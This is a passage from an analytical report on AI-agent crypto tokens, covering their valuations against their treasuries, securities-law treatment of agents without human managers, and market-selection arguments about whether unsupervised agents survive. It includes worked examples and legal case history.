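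Yu and colleagues give two figures for holders' combined peak gains, $2.4 billion and $3.85 billion, and do not reconcile them. Under either figure, most of the gains were unrealized and disappeared when prices fell.

The treasuries' $34.3 million is uncertain too. The study reports a large gain for ai16z's treasury, but the fund's assets under management had fallen from a peak of $23 million to $138,957 by 30 November 2025. The method treats any fall in a balance as a sale, so tokens moved to another wallet would count as realized gains. Holders had no reliable way to share in a treasury's profits in any case.

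### Prices compared with assets

Yu and colleagues also compared each token's highest market capitalization with the most its treasury ever held. The last column below shows the ratio, recalculated from their figures.

| Token | Peak market capitalization | Peak treasury | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | $2,717 million | $22,963,939 | 118 |
| Aiccelerate DAO | $275 million | $171,956 | 1,600 |
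| Vader AI | $143 million | $27,470 | 5,200 |
| Big PharmAI | $57.9 million | $694,838 | 83 |
| ICM | $28.4 million | $152,874 | 186 |
| Axelrod | $22.7 million | $2,244 | 10,100 |
| bAInance Labs | $7.8 million | $691,561 | 11 |
| TOPKEK | $2.3 million | $1,446,523 | 1.6 |
| kotopia | $1.1 million | $1,065,964 | 1.04 |
| Ribbita | $0.4 million | $25,317 | 17 |

Yu and colleagues write that the ratios for Vader AI and Axelrod both exceeded 10,000, but Vader AI's was only about 5,200 by their own figures. The ratios also tend to understate how high prices were relative to assets, because treasuries usually peaked days or weeks after the tokens did. The treasury on the day a token peaked was therefore often smaller than the figure in the table.

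For comparison, listed companies that hold crypto trade at one to three times the value of their assets. The study also cites ratios below 1 for large decentralized finance services such as Aave, but that comparison is less useful because customers own most of the assets in those services.

Buyers of most of these tokens were paying for something besides the treasury. They may have valued autonomy, but they may also have been paying for future profits, popular software, a joke or the chance to resell at a higher price. Ai16z's token probably gained from its software's popularity with other developers, which had little to do with whether AI Marc traded alone. The kotopia token, by contrast, was worth almost exactly what its treasury held, so an AI label did not guarantee a large premium.

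### Values in late 2026

Prices have not returned to those levels. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* reports that the old ai16z token had a total market value of about $305,000 in August 2026, more than 99.9% below its peak. Holders could exchange it for a newer ElizaOS token, so the figure may leave out some of the project's remaining value.

Xia and colleagues cite an estimate of $8.6 billion for all blockchain-based AI agents in December 2024. In their own survey from May 2026, Virtuals was worth about $409 million, roughly 90% of the combined value of the 13 projects listed. Most tokens for individual applications were worth less than $1 million.

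The larger totals for late 2026 mostly cover tokens other than agent tokens. CoinMarketCap's *AI Tokens Lead for a Second Day as Crypto Stalls* values all AI tokens at $25 billion, and Shen and colleagues' total of $16.03 billion also includes much more than agents. In *Web3 x AI Agents*, Shen and colleagues also set aside 216 tokens listed only as AI memecoins, which together were worth $497 million, much less than GOAT alone at its peak.

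### How the three views fare

Truth Terminal and ai16z are hard to reconcile with the view that investors reward removing human checks. GOAT reached hundreds of millions of dollars while Ayrey approved Truth Terminal's posts, and ai16z neared $100 million while people still carried out its trades. Buyers evidently did not require founders to give up control first.

Buyers of ai16z may instead have been paying for autonomy they expected later. The project promised in its FAQ that human involvement would shrink. If buyers were paying for that, the price should have risen when AI Marc began trading, or fallen as the promised autonomy was delayed. Nobody has published a test of this, and it would be hard to run because there is no agreed date for when autonomous trading began.

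Interviews with developers by Yu and colleagues give some support for oversight. The Virtuals team said successful agents tended to have founders who identified themselves publicly and knew a lot about trading. The ElizaOS team said language models at the time could not trade well without human insight. These comments fit the idea that investors value an accountable, competent person. But the interviews covered only two teams, and a founder can be well known and skilled without keeping the power to stop the agent.

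The lack of an obvious discount for unsupervised agents is weak evidence against the value of oversight, because most of the treasuries were very small. If Vader AI had lost everything it ever held, the loss would have been 0.02% of its token's peak value. For ai16z, it would have been 0.8%, and GOAT's price could move by 20 times that in a day. Even buyers who fully understood the risk would hardly have lowered their bids to account for losing such a treasury, though they might have worried about a scandal or insiders selling.

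The evidence best fits the view that buyers pay for a story. Prices had little to do with assets, false beliefs about who made GOAT helped to sell it, and a rumour about authorship halved its price. Seven of the ten tokens in the table also peaked between 26 December 2024 and 14 January 2025, although the agents did different things and had different owners.

Shared enthusiasm for AI agents could explain the synchronized peaks, but so could a rise and fall in crypto generally. The peaks also do not rule out a premium for autonomy, because unsupervised agents' tokens could have been worth more throughout even if they rose and fell with those of supervised agents. Testing for a premium requires comparing agents with and without human checks, and Yu and colleagues did not sort theirs that way. No published comparison isolates the effect of a human check on a token's price.

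### Testing for an autonomy premium

One way to look for a premium is to match agents that are alike except for who controls them. Each pair would need the same launch platform and launch month, and similar treasuries, trading volumes, numbers of followers and founders' reputations. Researchers would record what each founder claims about control separately from what an audit finds, which gives four groups:

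| | A person can stop the agent | Nobody can stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Founder claims full autonomy | False claim | True claim |
| Founder makes no such claim | Ordinary supervised agent | Autonomy without publicity |

If claims that an agent runs without human supervision raise its token's price, but whether humans actually control it makes no difference, buyers are paying for the claim. If unsupervised agents' tokens are worth more even when nobody advertises the lack of supervision, buyers must be finding out about it themselves and rewarding it.

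Auditing the agents is the hard part. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents could keep signed records linking each decision to a trade, or run in secure hardware, but the records would also have to cover who can change the agent's instructions. The sample also has to include failed tokens, because luck could look like the effect of autonomy if only the survivors were studied. Shen and colleagues had to drop 545 of the 1,837 listings they collected because the tokens had no market value.

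Matching cannot remove every difference, since founders who give up control may also be better programmers or better publicists. An event study partly avoids this by following the same token before and after its founder gives up a key. Researchers first estimate how the token normally moves with the market, then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × return on an index of AI tokens)

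Here a is the token's usual drift and b is its sensitivity to the index. If the index rises 10% on the day of the announcement and the token normally moves one and a half times as much, a 15% rise in the token is expected, so a 25% rise leaves ten percentage points unexplained.

Such a study would need many events. Suppose a token's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 15%. Over three days that becomes about 26%, so detecting an average effect of 10% with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power would take about 53 independent events. Comparing these events with equally well-publicized announcements that leave control unchanged would take about 106 of each. If several founders gave up control during the same wave of excitement, those events would not be fully independent.

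Researchers should also measure what founders receive, because founders do not necessarily gain from a higher market capitalization. Ayrey, for example, did not launch GOAT and owned about 0.1% of it. If the premium goes entirely to early traders, a founder has little reason to remove human checks. For each event, a study could add the trading fees the founder received to the proceeds of any token sales, then subtract the value of what the founder gave up.

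A launch platform could run the most convincing test by assigning checks at random. Virtuals, for example, could switch on its planned spending policies for a random half of new agents and display this clearly on each token's page. Founders' choices could not then explain any difference in price between the two halves. A second random split could vary only the wording on the page, to show how much of the difference came from the label.

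## Whether securities law favours tokens with no human manager

A founder might remove people from an agent-run venture to avoid securities law, even if buyers don't care who controls the agent. US securities law covers investments whose buyers depend on someone else's management, so a token with no manager may fall outside it. In the founder's inequality, l is the legal cost that a venture avoids by removing a human check.

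### The test from the citrus groves

In the 1940s the W. J. Howey Company sold strips of a Florida citrus grove, along with contracts to tend the trees and pay the buyers a share of the profits. Most of the buyers lived outside Florida and knew little about growing fruit. In 1946 the Supreme Court held that the company was selling investment contracts, which are securities.

The main guidance on applying this ruling to tokens is the SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026), which the two regulators released in March. The CFTC, or Commodity Futures Trading Commission, oversees derivatives and can pursue fraud in commodity markets. The release cannot change the Howey test, but it explains how the SEC will apply it. The test has four parts, although courts often count the last two as one:

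- Someone must invest money. Courts also count goods and services, but a token that the issuer gives away for nothing does not qualify.
- The money must go into a common enterprise, which usually means that the promoter pools it so that buyers gain or lose together.
- Buyers must reasonably expect a profit. People who buy something to use it are not investing.
- The profit must come from the efforts of others. Courts look for "essential managerial efforts", meaning work that decides whether the enterprise succeeds, and disregard clerical and technical tasks.

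A typical agent token may fail the second part. Buyers' money stays in the bonding curve, so it is not clearly a pool that funds the venture. A founder who sells tokens directly and spends the proceeds on building the agent has a weaker defence.

### What being a security costs

An issuer who sells an investment contract must register the sale with the SEC or qualify for an exemption. To register, the issuer must publish a detailed document with audited accounts and then file regular reports. If the issuer neither registers nor qualifies for an exemption, buyers can generally sue to get their money back.

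Exemptions are cheaper but limit who can buy. The SEC's proposal *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026) counts 581 issuers that made crypto-related offerings from 2017 to 2024 under Regulation D, the most widely used exemption. The median offering raised $1.2 million from ten investors. Almost all the investors were "accredited", meaning institutions or people who met a test of wealth, income or expertise. In 57% of the offerings, the issuer used a version of the exemption that allows public advertising but requires the issuer to sell only to accredited investors and verify their status.

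An issuer cannot verify the status of an anonymous buyer. If an agent-run venture's token is a security, the main drawback may therefore be the loss of anonymous capital rather than lawyers' fees. Very few token sellers have accepted that loss. The SEC found 636 crypto-related issuers across Regulation D and two smaller exemptions in nine years. People created about a thousand times as many tokens on pump.fun in September 2025 alone, though many were jokes that securities law may not cover.

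### From The DAO to memecoins

The SEC set out how the Howey test applies to tokens in its 2017 report on The DAO. The German company Slock.it designed The DAO as an investment fund run by code, much like today's agent-run funds. In spring 2016, buyers paid about $150 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for its tokens. Token holders were to vote on which projects to fund, and the code would then make the payments. Before the fund had backed any projects, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and diverted about a third of the money.

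The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities because buyers relied on the managerial work of Slock.it and of "curators", people Slock.it had chosen to vet proposals before each vote. It also found that voting gave holders little real control, partly because they were widely dispersed and used pseudonyms. The report therefore gave founders a reason to do without curators, who were a human check, but it also indicated that a vote among anonymous holders would not take a token outside securities law.

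In 2019 SEC staff published a framework with dozens of factors for judging whether a token was a security. Many concerned an "active participant", such as a promoter or sponsor whose work buyers might rely on. A token was more likely to be a security if such a person performed the essential tasks than if a dispersed community of users did. Giving up control could therefore make a token less likely to count as a security, but founders could not be sure how much control they had to give up.

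In February 2025, SEC staff stated that sales of typical memecoins are not securities transactions, because promoters do not pool buyers' money to develop a business and prices depend on speculation and popularity. They also warned that federal securities law therefore does not protect buyers. The staff statement has no legal force.

The March 2026 release replaced the 2019 framework and also gave the Commission's own view of memecoins. The SEC and CFTC divide tokens into five classes:

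| Class | What it covers | Is the token itself a security? |
|---|---|---|
| Digital commodity | Tokens that people need to use a working blockchain system, such as bitcoin and SOL | No |
| Digital collectible | Tokens bought for artistic, social or entertainment value, including memecoins | No |
| Digital tool | Tickets, memberships, credentials and similar items | No |
| Stablecoin | Tokens designed to keep a steady value against something like the dollar | Depends on the type |
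| Digital security | Shares, bonds and other securities recorded on a blockchain | Yes |

A token can fit more than one class or none, and it can move between classes. For example, a memecoin can become a digital commodity if it gains a function in a working system. The list of digital commodities includes Dogecoin and Shiba Inu, both of which began as jokes.

The issuer of an agent token in one of the first three classes can still fall under securities law if it sells the token as part of an investment contract. The company in the Howey case sold land this way, and the land was not a security either.

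### How promises create and end an investment contract

In their March release, the SEC and CFTC explain that a token becomes subject to an investment contract when its issuer attracts money by promising essential managerial efforts from which buyers would reasonably expect to profit.

The promise has to come from the issuer or someone acting for it. Claims by fans do not count unless the issuer authorized them or colluded in making them. The promise must also reach buyers before or during the sale, so a later promise cannot turn an earlier sale into a securities sale. The promise can come through a website, an official social media account, a technical paper or a private conversation. It probably creates an investment contract if it sets out a plan with milestones, named staff, funding and an explanation of how holders will profit, but probably does not if it is vague and has no workable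 plan.

The contract can pass to later buyers of the token for as long as they would reasonably expect the issuer to keep working on its promises. It ends when the issuer has done what it promised, judged by how the issuer described the promise. If a founder promised to make a project "decentralized" and defined the word, the SEC will apply the founder's definition.

The investment contract can also end if so much time passes without progress that nobody could still expect the issuer to do the work, or if the issuer announces clearly and widely that it is giving up. Shaw Walters's statement in August 2026 that the ai16z token was "dead" resembles such an announcement, whether or not that token was ever subject to an investment contract. Ending the contract does not excuse an unregistered sale or a false statement made while it existed.

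### The case that the rules reward removing people

A founder who sells tokens linked to a trading agent, and tells buyers that an experienced team will supervise the agent and improve its strategy, has promised managerial efforts and probably has to register or find an exemption. The same founder would have a better chance of selling freely to anonymous buyers by telling them that the agent is finished and nobody will manage it, even though nobody would then be there to correct its mistakes.

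Under the March release, a token sale is more likely to involve an investment contract if the founder names the staff, publishes a budget and sets milestones. Those details also help buyers judge a venture, and Howell, Niessner and Yermack found that disclosure and commitment went with success in earlier token sales. A founder who sells a joke token without such details faces less legal risk.

The rules therefore discourage promises of human work, but they may not discourage human checks, because a founder can keep a check without promising anything about it. How much this distinction matters depends on what the founder is selling.

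### Three hypothetical tokens

Suppose a stranger launches a memecoin and a well-known AI agent then praises it, as happened with GOAT. The stranger has promised nothing, and the agent's operator did not issue the token. The token is probably a digital collectible that people can sell without registering it, whether or not a person approves the agent's posts.

The result could change if the operator launched the token. The agent's account might then count as one of the issuer's official channels, and an unsupervised agent could announce that its team was about to build a profitable business for token holders. Such a post, if detailed, might make the operator's later sales subject to an investment contract. The operator would therefore have a legal reason to keep having a person review posts before they go out.

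Suppose a team sells tokens and promises to use the money to build a trading agent. The team gives a timetable and explains how the agent's success will raise the token's price. This is close to the example of an investment contract in the SEC and CFTC release. The team must register the sale or find an exemption, even if it intends the finished agent to run without a human manager.

The wording of the team's promise determines what ends the contract. A team that promised an agent no human can control has to give up control to fulfil the promise, while a team that promised an agent with a spending limit and an emergency stop can fulfil it and keep both. The SEC and CFTC allow an issuer to continue work that is not essential and managerial, which might well include pressing a stop button in an emergency. Choosing the agent's trades every week would be much harder to fit within that exception.

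A token that pays its holder a share of an agent's income cannot belong to any of the three classes that are never securities in themselves, because those classes exclude tokens with rights to the income or profits of a business. If a company runs the agent and owes holders their share, the token looks like a digital security.

The answer is less clear if no company exists and code makes the payments. The SEC and CFTC describe some digital securities as paying out money from a "central party", defined as a person, an entity or a group with operational, economic or voting control. A founder could argue that an agent with no controller is none of these. But the agencies' release also follows the Supreme Court in putting economic reality above form, and a payment from the profits of a trading business looks very much like a dividend, whether or not a human supervises the agent.

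### Silence, control and supervision

A legal rule could reward a founder for making no promises, for having no controlling person, or for leaving the agent without a human check. These three features often appear together in marketing, but each can exist without the others.

| What the founder does | Legal benefit under the March release | Can a human check remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Promises no managerial work | Large, because the investment contract depends on promises | Yes, if the founder does not sell the token on the strength of it |
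| Leaves no person or group in control of the system | Some, mainly for tokens that run a blockchain system | Yes, if the check falls short of control |
| Removes the last person who can approve, block or stop the agent | None directly | No |

Whether a token is a digital commodity still depends partly on who controls its system. The SEC and CFTC call a system decentralized if it operates autonomously and no person or group has operational, economic or voting control. A digital commodity needs a working system with no central party that oversees participation or distributes rewards, but the system does not have to be decentralized. Most agent tokens run on someone else's blockchain, so they will rarely qualify as digital commodities.

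The inequality shows why the distinction between promises and checks matters. In the earlier example, removing the check saved $100,000 but added $300,000 in expected losses. Suppose buyers foresee and bear the whole loss and pay no autonomy premium, and complying with securities law costs a hypothetical $250,000.

| What brings the legal cost | l, in thousands of dollars | Gain from removing the check | Outcome |
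|---|---|---|---|
| Having a check at all | 250 | 350 | The check goes |
| Making other managerial promises | 0 | 100 | The check stays |
| Promising buyers that people will supervise the agent | 250 | 350 | The check goes |

In the middle row, the founder can avoid the legal cost by staying silent about the check, so removing it brings no further gain. This assumes that buyers can see the check for themselves, for example in the published code of the agent's wallet. In the last row, the founder must promise supervision to make buyers believe in it. If a court treats that supervision as an essential managerial effort, the legal cost of the promise exceeds its value to the founder.

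The rules may therefore favour some human checks over others. A spending limit that the founder built into the wallet before the sale requires no promise of future work, but a reviewer who reads every large transaction has to keep working after the sale. Buyers will value the reviewer only if somebody promises that the reviews will continue. Founders who want to advertise safety thus have a legal reason to choose the limit, even where a reviewer would catch more mistakes.

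### Whether software's work counts as the efforts of others

If the developers of the income-sharing token finish the agent, sell the tokens and leave, the profits then come from decisions made by software. Whether the token is a security could depend on whether those decisions count as the efforts of others. The SEC and CFTC leave this question open in their release, since their account of investment contracts does not mention AI agents.

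Older cases suggest that people's efforts can matter even when an investment depends largely on natural processes. The release cites courts that found investment contracts in sales of beavers, chinchillas and Scotch whisky. Animals breed and whisky ages naturally, as fruit grew on the Howey company's trees, but buyers still depended on promoters to organize the business. A court could likewise reason that an agent's profits depend on the people who chose its model, wrote its instructions, and repair it when it breaks.

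A founder could answer that keeping software running is technical work, which does not count. The release attributes bitcoin's value to the "programmatic operation" of its system, and a finished agent is also a program in operation. But bitcoin's software applies the same published rules to every transaction, while a trading agent decides what to buy and when to sell, as a human fund manager does. The comparison is more convincing for an agent that follows a simple fixed rule.

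The timing of the human work also matters. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Washington considered Life Partners, which sold shares in the life insurance policies of terminally ill people. The company did its skilled work, choosing and pricing the policies, before the sale. After that, the profit depended mainly on when the insured person died. The court held that work done before the sale was not enough by itself to make the shares securities. In 2005 another appeals court rejected such a strict rule in a case about a similar business, Mutual Benefits. Developers who finish an agent before selling tokens and then do no further work could therefore fare better in one court than in the other.

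BitConnect, a crypto lending scheme, is a closer factual match. Its promoters said a trading bot would earn high returns with customers' deposits. The SEC sued in 2021, alleging that the scheme was an unregistered securities offering as well as a fraud. The case is a limited guide because BitConnect supposedly operated the bot itself, and the SEC alleged that the promoters had diverted the deposits instead of using them for trading. But it suggests that a seller cannot avoid securities law merely by attributing the profits to a machine.

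Under any of these approaches, founders who keep improving an agent are in a weaker legal position than founders who have left for good. This is the closest the law comes to rewarding the removal of people. A court might count a founder's continuing work to fix the agent's faults as a reason to treat its token as a security.

### Liability that remains when the manager leaves

A founder who escapes registration can still face a fraud case. False claims about an investment contract are illegal even if the contract later ends. Prosecutors can charge wire fraud whether or not a token is a security. The SEC and CFTC also note that most non-security tokens could count as commodities, which would subject them to the CFTC's rules against fraud and manipulation. A founder who claims that no human controls an agent while secretly controlling it takes the same kind of risk as the founder of the app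 Nate, who allegedly lied about how much of its work was automated.

Removing the company behind a project can also put its members' own money at risk. In many US states, people who run a business together for profit form a general partnership, even if they never meant to. Unlike a company's shareholders, each partner can be personally liable for the business's debts.

Ooki DAO shows how an attempt to avoid regulation can backfire. The founders of bZeroX ran a crypto trading service and in 2021 handed it to a community of token holders. One founder said that if regulators asked the founders to comply, they could do nothing because the community would control the project. The CFTC accused the service of offering illegal trading, settled with the company and its founders for $250,000, and sued the community, Ooki DAO, as an unincorporated association of holders who had voted. Nobody defended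 it in court, and in June 2023 a judge ordered the association to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

Lido DAO lets people earn rewards by locking up ether, and holders of its token vote on how to run it. A buyer who had lost money on the token sued. In November 2024 a federal judge in California held that Lido DAO could plausibly be a general partnership, and that three of its investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, could plausibly be partners because of their alleged part in running it. He dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not allege enough involvement. This early ruling let the case against the other three continue but did not decide whether they were liable.

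These cases raise θ, the share of losses that buyers both bear and foresee, for investors whom a victim can identify. A venture capital firm that might have to pay for an agent's frauds has good reason to ask who can stop the agent, while anonymous holders have much less to fear. The threat of partnership liability may lead well-known investors to demand that the venture form a proper company, or to stay away, leaving the riskiest ventures to anonymous buyers.

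The liability could also discourage token holders from voting to restrain a dangerous agent, which is one of the few human checks they have. In its case, the CFTC treated people as members of Ooki DAO because they had voted, and the Lido ruling depended on active involvement. A holder who votes to restrain an agent may therefore take on more legal risk than one who does nothing.

### The bill that would have tested control

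Congress has considered making control more important. The CLARITY Act would create a framework for crypto markets. It would give most of the oversight to the CFTC and the rest to the SEC, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

The version that the House of Representatives passed in July 2025 defined a "mature" blockchain system as one not controlled by any person or group under common control. Among other things, the system had to work, run on open code and follow published rules. Nobody could have the power to change how it operated unilaterally, and no person or group acting together could own 20% or more of its tokens. An issuer could certify to the SEC that its system was mature, and the SEC could object.

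Founders would have a more direct reason to give up power under this test than under the March release. If the test applied to an agent's own software, one person's ability to rewrite the agent's instructions could keep the system from counting as mature, and a pause button might do the same. Splitting that power among several independent people would be legally safer. The ownership limit would also affect many launches. A creator who bought 24.8% of a token's supply, as in the Pear by Virtuals example, would have to sell some of it.

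On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the Clarity Act, which needed 60 votes. Every Democrat and four Republicans opposed it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). NPR reports that critics found the bill too lenient and that its supporters must decide whether to try again.

### The SEC's proposed exemptions

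The SEC has proposed rules that would make it cheaper for token issuers to promise human work. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026), a law firm's note, dates the proposal to 18 August and describes it as much narrower than the CLARITY Act. A "startup exemption" would let an issuer raise up to $5 million over four years, and a "fundraising exemption" would allow up to $75 million a year. Under either exemption, issuers would have to describe their plans and would still be subject to the rules against fraud and manipulation. Those raising more than $20 million a year would also have to publish audited accounts, according to the fact sheet for the SEC's *Regulation Crypto Assets*.

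Suppose the startup exemption cut the legal cost in the earlier example from $250,000 to $150,000. A founder who promised supervision would then prevent $300,000 of expected losses at a total cost of $250,000, so keeping the human check would be worthwhile. The exemption could therefore help supervised ventures most, because unsupervised memecoins can already avoid registration.

The larger exemption would require human managers. The SEC would limit it to organizations formed and mainly run in the United States, with US citizens or residents as a majority of their executive officers or directors, so a venture with no officers could not qualify. Neither exemption would cover tokens that are themselves securities, so the income-sharing token might not benefit. Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm, adds that an issuer could not use either exemption to sell a token and company stock as a package.

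The proposal also contains a safe harbour that supports the opposite conclusion. An issuer could declare an investment contract over once it had finished or permanently stopped all the managerial work it had promised, and did not intend to promise more. It would have to file a public certificate giving its reasons. Steptoe's *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets* observes that both exemptions and the safe harbour depend on the issuer's essential managerial efforts.

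An issuer that abandons its project could use this safe harbour, as could one that succeeds. The SEC seems aware of the problem, because it asks whether to restrict the safe harbour to issuers that have kept their promises. That restriction would remove much of the reward for abandoning a project. As proposed, the safe harbour would bind only the SEC, so a token buyer could still ask a court to find that the token was a security.

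The law firm Davis Polk notes that the safe harbour would not apply to the separate laws on investment companies and investment advisers, which contain nearly identical definitions of a security. It expects this to worry companies that hold crypto treasuries. A founder who had handed management of a fund to an AI agent could satisfy the safe harbour and still have to work out whether the fund itself needs to register.

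Law360's *SEC Crypto Offering Plan Draws State Outcry, Industry Ideas* reports that states and watchdog groups asked the SEC to withdraw the proposal, while crypto companies wanted higher fundraising limits. *US Senators Warn SEC's Crypto Proposal Could Weaken Securities Laws and Oversight* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that in late November, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen urged the agency to withdraw two crypto measures, which they said could weaken investor protection and create loopholes.

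### The European approach

The obligations in the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied in full since the end of 2024, depend mostly on who offers a token or provides a service, and much less on what the issuer promises. Someone who offers a memecoin to the public may have to form a legal entity and publish a document describing the token and its risks, even if they promise no managerial work. Small offers are exempt, including those that raise no more than €1 million in a year. A founder who benefits under the March release by making no promises would therefore gain less from doing so in Europe.

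MiCA also rewards removing people. Its introductory text excludes services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary". It does not define full decentralization, but it covers services that a person or company controls indirectly, even if part of the service is decentralized. An operator who can change a trading agent's instructions or withdraw its money would probably not qualify for the exclusion. An operator who can only pause the agent has a stronger case, but not a certain one. The same text exempts tokens with no identifiable issuer from the rules on issuing, which could reward founders for hiding their identity as well as for giving up control.

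An agent that manages other people's crypto in Europe and does not meet this standard needs an authorized company behind it. That company must have its effective management in the EU and at least one director who lives there. A founder who gives up almost all control may still need authorization, but may no longer need it after giving up the rest.

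## Whether losses move capital back to supervised agents

Buyers who misjudge agents at first may correct the mistake later. If agents without human checks lose more money, the people who fund them should end up poorer or more careful, and capital should move back to supervised agents. Fama and Jensen relied on a process like this when they predicted which organizations would last. This old economic argument depends on conditions that agent-run ventures may not meet.

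### The argument from survival

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms with profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever their managers intended or understood. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and they look wise even though they chose it by luck.

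Milton Friedman used similar reasoning in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) quotes the passage, in which Friedman allows one exception: a losing business can carry on "only by the addition of resources from the outside". Such funding would be a rescue for an ordinary firm, but many agent-run ventures normally run on it because their income comes from people buying and trading a token.

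Attention therefore plays the same role as gas in Alchian's road example. The ventures that survive will be those that are good at attracting attention, even if they are terrible at managing money.

Luck also produces survivors. Alchian borrows the mathematician Émile Borel's example of two million Parisians who pair off to toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the players are level again, and after ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing. Suppose founders launch 10,000 unsupervised agents, each with a one-in-ten chance of ruin every month. After four years, about 64 would still be running with spotless records, and they would differ from the other 9,936 only in luck.

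Those 64 matter because people copy success. Alchian expected firms, which usually cannot work out for themselves what is best, to imitate whatever the visible winners had in common. If the winners all advertise that no human is in charge, new founders will advertise it too.

The other way to learn is trial and error, which Alchian thought worked only if people could tell success from failure and each step towards the best arrangement was an improvement. He compared a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. Adding a human reviewer is a step down of this kind, because the firm has to pay the salary at once but can't see the disasters the reviewer prevents.

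Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximize their expected dividends almost surely fail eventually, while firms that follow other rules have a chance of surviving indefinitely and can attract new money. An agent's treasury that never pays token holders anything might therefore outlast one that maximizes their expected payouts.

### Investors who are wrong and stay in the market

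By the same argument, investors with mistaken beliefs should lose money to investors with accurate ones until they no longer affect prices. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) built a model in which this may not happen. Their "noise traders" mistake false signals for information and trade on them.

The model has two assets that pay the same fixed income. One has a fixed price, and the price of the other depends on what noise traders think of it. A well-informed investor could bet against the noise traders, but their opinions might become even more extreme, and the investor may have to sell before the price recovers. Well-informed investors therefore bet cautiously and hold the second asset only if it is cheap enough to make up for this risk. Noise traders who are moderately optimistic hold more of it, so they can earn more on average as compensation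 for a risk that noise traders themselves create.

Their average extra return is

ρ − (1 + r)²(ρ² + σ²) / (2γμσ²)

Here ρ is the noise traders' average over-optimism, σ² is how much their opinions vary, μ is their share of all investors, γ is how much all investors dislike risk, and r is the safe rate of return. The first ρ is their gain from holding more of the risky asset. The numerator contains two costs: noise traders push up the price they pay, and they tend to buy when other noise traders are buying. These costs shrink when noise traders are numerous and all investors strongly dislike risk, because fewer people are then willing to bet against them.

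In an extended version of the model, new investors copy whichever group has recently earned more. Noise traders tend to take over the market if they start above a certain share of it, and to vanish if they start below. When the asset's income is itself uncertain, they never die out completely, at least when investors switch groups slowly. But if newcomers judge each strategy by how well off it leaves people after accounting for risk, the noise traders gradually disappear. So their survival depends a lot on whether new buyers look only at the profits others post online or also consider how much those people could have lost.

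This mechanism doesn't fit agent tokens very well. Under it, noise traders earn more only when the asset is priced below its true worth, but most of the agent tokens Yu and colleagues examined peaked at many times the value of their treasuries, and holders as a group lost money. De Long and colleagues mention in passing a possibility that fits better. Even if nobody copies the losers, new noise traders may keep arriving, under what they call the P. T. Barnum rule that one "is born every minute".

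In a later paper, *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) found that investors who misjudge how risky an investment is can be almost certain to end up with a high share of all wealth, as long as their trading does not move prices. This can happen even though they take too much risk and spend more than others do.

A made-up investment shows how that is possible. Each year it is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 30%. A cautious person who keeps 20% of their savings in it will typically grow their savings by 1.7% a year. Someone who underestimates the danger and keeps 60% in it will typically gain 3.2% a year, and after 50 years will typically have about twice as much as the cautious person. The mistake helps because the cautious person invests less than the amount that maximizes typical growth. A much bigger mistake would not help. Someone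 who borrowed at no interest to invest 150% of their savings would typically lose 1.9% a year.

Nobody in this example loses everything at once, but an agent that controls a whole treasury can. One such loss ends the venture, however well it did before. An investor who spreads money over many agents can therefore survive mistaken optimism more easily than any one agent without a spending limit.

More generally, *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that survival in a "complete" market, where people can trade a contract on every event that matters to them, depends only on people's patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. Among equally patient people, the market favors those with more accurate beliefs. This can fail in an incomplete market. According to the introduction of an earlier version (Blume and Easley, 2002), a trader who is too optimistic about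 an asset may save so much that the extra savings outweigh the bad investment. Pessimism can have the same effect, so there is no general rule about which mistake helps a trader survive.

Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, presents a counterexample to one theorem in the 2006 paper. That theorem gave a condition for a trader's share of wealth to shrink to zero in complete markets, so the correction does not change the conclusion that selection can fail in incomplete markets.

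Agent tokens trade in a very incomplete market. Sceptics cannot bet against a token on a bonding curve, so a sceptic who is right about the danger avoids a loss but gains no extra money to put into supervised agents.

### A worked example of capital moving back and forth

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from data. Unsupervised ventures hold 20% of the capital invested in agents. Because they save on staff and attract more buyers, their capital grows by a factor of 1.12 each quarter relative to that of supervised ventures. If s is their share at the start, their share after eight quarters, s′, satisfies

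s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × 1.12⁸

Over two years, the ratio of unsupervised to supervised capital grows by a factor of 2.48, from 0.25 to 0.62, and the unsupervised share rises from 20% to about 38%. An accident then destroys 60% of the unsupervised ventures' capital, which returns the ratio to about 0.25 and the share to about 20%. One loss of this size every two years is just enough to keep the unsupervised share from growing over time.

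That result assumes that the ventures bear the whole loss and nobody replaces the money. Supervised capital stays at 80 units throughout the table.

| After eight quarters | Unsupervised capital | Share of all capital |
|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 49.5 | 38% |
| The ventures bear the whole loss | 19.8 | 20% |
| New buyers replace half of it | 34.7 | 30% |
| Outsiders bear 70% of it | 40.6 | 34% |
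| Outsiders bear all of it | 49.5 | 38% |

If outsiders bear 70% of the damage every time, the judgment-proof problem extends to the whole market, and unsupervised ventures will hold 51% of the capital after a second two-year cycle despite having caused two disasters.

New buyers also weaken the correction if they believe the next agent will be better, even when they know about the accident. They may be right, since AI models improve quickly.

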